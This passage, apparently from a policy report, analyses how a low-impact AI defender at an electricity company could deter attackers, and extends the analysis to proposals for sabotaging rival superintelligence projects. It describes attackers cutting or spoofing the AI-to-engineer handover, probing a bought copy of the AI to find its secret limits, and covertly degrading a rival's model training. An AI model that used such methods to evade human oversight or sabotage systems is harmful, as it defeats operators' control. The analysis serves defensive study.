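Defences deter only attackers who know about them. *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, a book review in per Concordiam, reports Martin Libicki's suggestion that defenders demonstrate how little even a successful cyberattack would achieve. But an article in Fletcher Security Review warns that showing an adversary one's cyber capabilities reveals what one knows about the adversary, and the adversary then changes its tools. A public drill in which the company restores power from backups gives away less, because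 attackers learn that recovery is quick but not how to prevent it.

The attacker can respond by corrupting the backups before making any threat, choosing a less prepared target, or striking before the defences are ready. Borghard and Lonergan (2023), in *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace*, therefore favour operations that counter the attacker's own cyber activity over simply improving defences. A low-impact defender could do some of this, but attackers often work through other people's hijacked machines, and disabling one of those might shut down a clinic.

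Denial also requires resources. In Nakao's model of how defenders divide their military resources, defenders roughly as strong as the attacker concentrate on denial, much stronger ones develop both denial and punishment, and much weaker ones rely on punishment alone. Nakao's example of a weak defender is North Korea since the Cold War. A weak defender with a low-impact commitment is in a bad position because it has renounced punishment, the strategy that weak defenders rely on in the model. It does better when it needs to protect only a few things, or when someone stronger will pay for the protection.

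### Many small responses

A defender that cannot make one large response might make many small ones. The Stimson Center (2025) recommends lawful, proportionate responses to cyberattacks, including sanctions, indictments and diplomatic measures. None of these needs to cause large or irreversible harm, and a defender can repeat or combine them.

These responses deter only if they hurt enough. In *Double deterrence*, Zagare (2023) distinguishes a credible threat from a capable one, which would leave the opponent worse off than under the status quo. Deterring a dissatisfied opponent requires a capable threat. A low-impact defender's threats are usually credible, because they take little effort to carry out and its rule allows them, but it is doubtful that they are capable.

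In the worked example with q = 1, the attacker gets 6 by escalating and −1 by staying at the lower level, so later responses must reduce its payoff by more than 7 to deter it. Suppose sanctions reduce its payoff by 0.2 a month. The total would reach 7 after 35 months. But if the attacker cares 3 percent less about each month than about the one before, even permanent sanctions amount to a reduction of only about 6.7, so it would accept them and keep the prize.

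Stronger, conditional sanctions would work better. For the same attacker, a prize worth 10 is equivalent to 0.3 a month for ever. If sanctions impose a loss of more than 0.3 a month and end when the attacker returns the prize, it does better to return it. An attacker that foresees this will not accept a loss of 4 to seize something it would soon hand back. Truman used this kind of sanction when he cut off supplies to de Gaulle, and it worked because the French army could not easily get supplies elsewhere.

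Powell's 1989 model of limited retaliation gives some support for small responses, since states in the model preferred smaller, less destructive options. But Powell also found that having such options may make a nuclear exchange more likely, because each side can start one with less harm to itself.

The model's states could always do more damage later. A low-impact defender has this advantage only if its limit applies to each response separately. If the limit applies to the total, an attacker that knows the total is 5 and stands to gain 6 still comes out ahead by escalating. But a per-response limit would let a defender do great harm through many small responses, which is probably not what the people who wrote the rule wanted.

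Timing also favours the attacker. A blackout does its harm in a day, while sanctions take months, and the defender must keep them up while its own public wants the crisis to end. In an argument summarised in per Concordiam, the political scientist James Wirtz says that when deterrence fails, a conflict becomes a test of who will endure a long struggle to reverse the result. The attacker is betting that the defender will not endure that struggle.

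Small responses have little effect on a criminal gang with no trade to restrict or diplomats to expel. NSI (2024) describes several models for deterring violent non-state groups, including two that can use limited measures. Triadic deterrence puts pressure on the government that shelters the group, which works only if that government can control it. Cumulative deterrence discourages the group through repeated setbacks, which takes years, and the defender must be able to survive the attacks during that time.

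### Divided authority

The electricity company can also apply the low-impact rule only to its AI system, so that an intruder still has to reckon with people who could order a regional shutdown. This protects against drastic mistakes by the AI, but the company as a whole is not low-impact, because people could still make such mistakes.

The military precedent is the tripwire, a small force placed in harm's way. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) explains that a tripwire exists to trigger retaliation, whereas a denial force must itself be able to stop or hurt the invader. A low-impact AI can do part of both jobs by isolating machines to slow the intruder and alerting people who have stronger options.

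A drastic response now depends on several things going right, so the attacker must weigh the chance of each. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the engineers would be willing to order a shutdown, and a 60 percent chance that they would decide in time. The overall chance is then 30 percent. That is above the 19 percent needed to deter escalation in the worked example, provided a shutdown would harm the attacker as much as the disaster assumed there. If the attacker also has a 50 percent chance of blocking the message to the engineers, the overall chance falls to 15 percent, which is too low to deter escalation.

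An attacker therefore has good reason to target the handover from machine to people. It might cut communications, impersonate an engineer, or send so many false alarms that staff stop taking them seriously. The designers must decide what the AI should do if it loses contact. If it shuts down the region, anyone who can cut a cable can cause a blackout, but if it carries on with small responses, cutting the cable keeps the conflict at a level that is safe for the attacker. A better design would give the engineers a separate warning when contact fails and switches they can operate without the AI.

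Delay is harder to fix. A committee that needs an hour to decide is unlikely to stop an intruder that can finish in ten minutes. People could authorise a shutdown in advance under stated conditions, but an attacker who learned the conditions could stay just below them or fake them. The AI can use its permitted responses to slow the attack, which raises the chance that people decide in time.

People may also decide not to escalate. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz indicating that others perceive automated systems as a commitment device. Giving the decision to people removes that advantage, since an attacker can hope to frighten or persuade them. An ally may also not want to take risks for someone else's city, as NATO found during the Cold War.

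### Doubt about the limit

A defender can also leave its rule unchanged and tell attackers less about it. To make them think a drastic response is more likely, it might keep the rule secret, describe it vaguely, or publish it with an exception for emergencies.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that vague warnings can deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. The absence of such an attack is weak evidence that vagueness works, because a state with access to the grid may be saving an attack for a war. The warning also comes from a country that has nuclear weapons, whereas a low-impact defender would be hinting at a response it has ruled out.

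Keeping a limit secret protects a defender only if some similar defenders really have no limit. Suppose an attacker cannot tell electricity companies apart. If about one in five would order a regional shutdown, the risk of facing that one protects the other four. If only one in twenty would, the attacker is willing to escalate against all of them, so the company without a limit has a reason to prove that it has none. Once it does, the attacker can infer that the silent companies have limits. Secrecy therefore tends to fail when defenders without limits are rare.

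An attacker may also discover a secret limit by testing it, as GPT-5.2's opponents did in Payne's simulated crises. If the defender is a commercially available AI system, an attacker could buy a copy and try thousands of attacks on it in private.

Keeping the rule secret seriously weakens accountability. Customers and regulators cannot check whether a company is following a rule they have not seen, and the company could loosen it without anyone noticing. The company could show the full rule to a regulator and publish only a summary, but then the public would have to trust the regulator, and more people would know a secret that attackers want.

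A defender that makes a real exception for emergencies has raised its limit in those cases, and an attacker who wants a blackout can try to create an emergency. If the company is only bluffing about the exception, it is lying to its customers as well as to attackers.

### A public rule about signals

Sawada and colleagues propose a way to use uncertainty without keeping the rule secret. Before the defender knows how strongly it will feel about a future dispute, it publicly commits to a rule that links its resolve to a visible, costly action, such as a military exercise. If a challenge comes, it can still choose whether to fight or back down.

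Without such a rule, a resolved defender has to spend enough to discourage an unresolved one from copying it. In one of the paper's numerical illustrations, an unresolved defender values the prize at 0.8, and certainty of resistance would deter 40 percent of challengers. It would therefore spend up to 0.32 (40 percent of 0.8) to pass as resolved, so a resolved defender must spend at least that much. A binding rule makes copying impossible, so the signal only has to be visible, and spending the minimum available, 0.1, is enough.

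The signal's meaning reverses if the defender is more likely than not to be resolved. The cheapest rule then makes the defender spend money only when it is unresolved, so doing nothing indicates resolve. With the same illustrative values and a 75 percent chance of high resolve, the formulas imply that the rule raises the defender's average payoff from about 0.80 to 1.01 without changing the probability of war.

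A defender can deter more challengers in this model by arranging to reveal whether it will fight, even though this sometimes exposes its weakness. If challengers think there is a 25 percent chance that the defender will fight, only about 5 percent of them stay away. A rule that reveals the truth deters 40 percent of challengers in the quarter of cases where the defender will fight, or 10 percent overall. The opposite is true in the worked example, which has one attacker with known payoffs. A 25 percent chance of disaster is enough to stop that attacker, so silence protects every defender, while a revealing rule would expose three out of four. A defender facing many attackers with very different motives is closer to the model of Sawada and colleagues.

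The proposal cannot help a defender that will never escalate, because spending money on signals has no value in the model if neither a resolved nor an unresolved defender would fight. The proposal could help under divided authority, where the engineers' willingness to order a shutdown might vary from month to month. A law could require the company to put extra repair crews on duty whenever its board had authorised a shutdown. An intruder would then know when the threat was real, and the absence of extra crews would also reveal when the board had not authorised a shutdown.

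Sawada and colleagues suggest using laws and automated algorithms to make the rule binding, and point to the American alert-level system as a partial precedent. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert McNamara advised against lowering the alert that day because Moscow would notice immediately, but he wanted the bombers to stand down soon because the alert was using up large quantities of spare parts. The paper leaves open what happens when the defender can sometimes depart from its rule. A board that had authorised nothing would be tempted to send out the crews anyway, and if it did so often, sending them would no longer signal anything.

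### Refusing concessions

The defender can adopt a policy of refusal without raising its limit. In the game, this policy removes the attacker's payoff of 10 from an immediate concession, so the attacker no longer has a reason to make a threat only to win that concession.

Refusal works best when the attacker needs the defender's consent. Suppose a blackout could never win the machines by itself (q = 0) but would do the company 30 units of harm. The company would keep the machines but end up with 10 − 30 = −20 if the intruder caused a blackout, and would get 6 from a conflict in kind if it did not. The company should refuse as long as the chance of a blackout is below about 23 percent. An intruder that cared only about the machines would not cause a blackout, because doing so would leave it with −4 instead of −1.

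Some attackers have a reason to spend the extra 3. A gang that plans to extort 10 from each of 100 other victims would cover the cost if the blackout raised the share of them who paid by more than 0.3 percentage points. A gang with many future victims is therefore more likely to carry out a useless threat than one with a single target. Other attackers may act from anger or malice, or may have set the machines to cause a blackout automatically. An attacker may also not believe the refusal until it tests it.

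A defender can also gain from refusing a demand if its reputation for refusing deters later ones. In Zagare's Double Deterrence Game, a second challenger watches the defender's response to the first and can then make its own demand. Suppose escalation is certain to succeed, so that refusing leaves the defender with −8 and conceding with 0. If conceding brings further demands that the defender would also meet, at a loss of 10 each, it does better to refuse once it expects more than 0.8 such demands, provided that refusing deters them. The same reasoning supports governments' policies against paying ransom, although the evidence that those policies deter kidnappers is mixed.

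A policy of refusal is more believable when nobody can easily break it. The company could divide control so that no single manager can order the engineers to stop, or let the AI keep isolating machines automatically. This also protects the managers, since there is less point in threatening someone who cannot comply. But the policy will also hold when yielding would be wiser.

The company can reduce this danger by separating concessions from precautions. It could refuse to give up the machines but wait an hour before isolating the next one, while hospitals start their generators. The intruder might then make a new threat every hour to gain more time. A fixed limit on the total delay would prevent that but sacrifice some safety. Refusal offers little protection, however, against an attacker that can take what it wants by force, so the defender must again rely on denial.

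### Deterrence by sabotage

States that compete to build advanced AI may face a similar problem on a much larger scale. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if one state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every state expects this, none should try. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

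The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues depends on a ladder of escalation. It begins with espionage and covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading the training of an AI model. It then moves to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, physical attacks on them, and finally broader hostilities that threaten other assets. They want states to make these steps clear in advance, so that a rival does not mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that attacks on them would put fewer civilians at risk.

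Their advice on defences is the reverse of the advice to a low-impact defender. They recommend understandings against heavily fortifying data centres, because the threat of sabotage could not restrain the owner of a project that nobody could sabotage. The precedent is the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. In this report's terms, the state bidding for dominance is the attacker, and the saboteur is defending the status quo. Critics dispute these roles. Hendrycks and Khoja, who regard the threat of sabotage as self-defence, report that Iskander Rehman and colleagues call it "unilateral and coercive".

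In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis objects that sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers can return to the last good copy of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A project that needs 24 months of undisturbed work would still finish in 36 if saboteurs destroyed two months of progress in every six. If the prize is world dominance, a year's delay is unlikely to deter anyone, so the saboteur would have to threaten other assets, which would move the strategy from denial to the more dangerous threat of punishment.

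Rehman and colleagues add that giving up a project leaves its owner about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the threat of sabotage may be credible but not, in Zagare's terms, capable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still be useful if it slows a rival, makes the rival spend money on protection, and steers it away from the most dangerous methods. They also expect escalating pressure to reveal whether the rival is determined to dominate. But if it is, both the rival and the saboteur will have to face the higher steps of the escalation ladder.

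The saboteur must also know when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. MIRI doubts that outsiders could detect this in time, since a state could approach the line in small steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the proposal's supporters underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Inspections would help, but Abecassis points out that the plan is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, yet a state needs some of their information to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think that automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also think that red lines can start out vague and become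 clearer through talks.

Other proposals rely less on escalation. Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) considers how a state could discourage attacks on its own AI projects by hardening and concealing them, threatening retaliation, or offering rivals reassurance such as shared technology. Retaliation is difficult when a state cannot tell who sabotaged it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

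A state committed to low-impact responses could adopt either of these, or could use only the lowest steps of the sabotage ladder. If it chose sabotage and its rival knew where it would stop, the rival could plan for the expected delays and continue the project.
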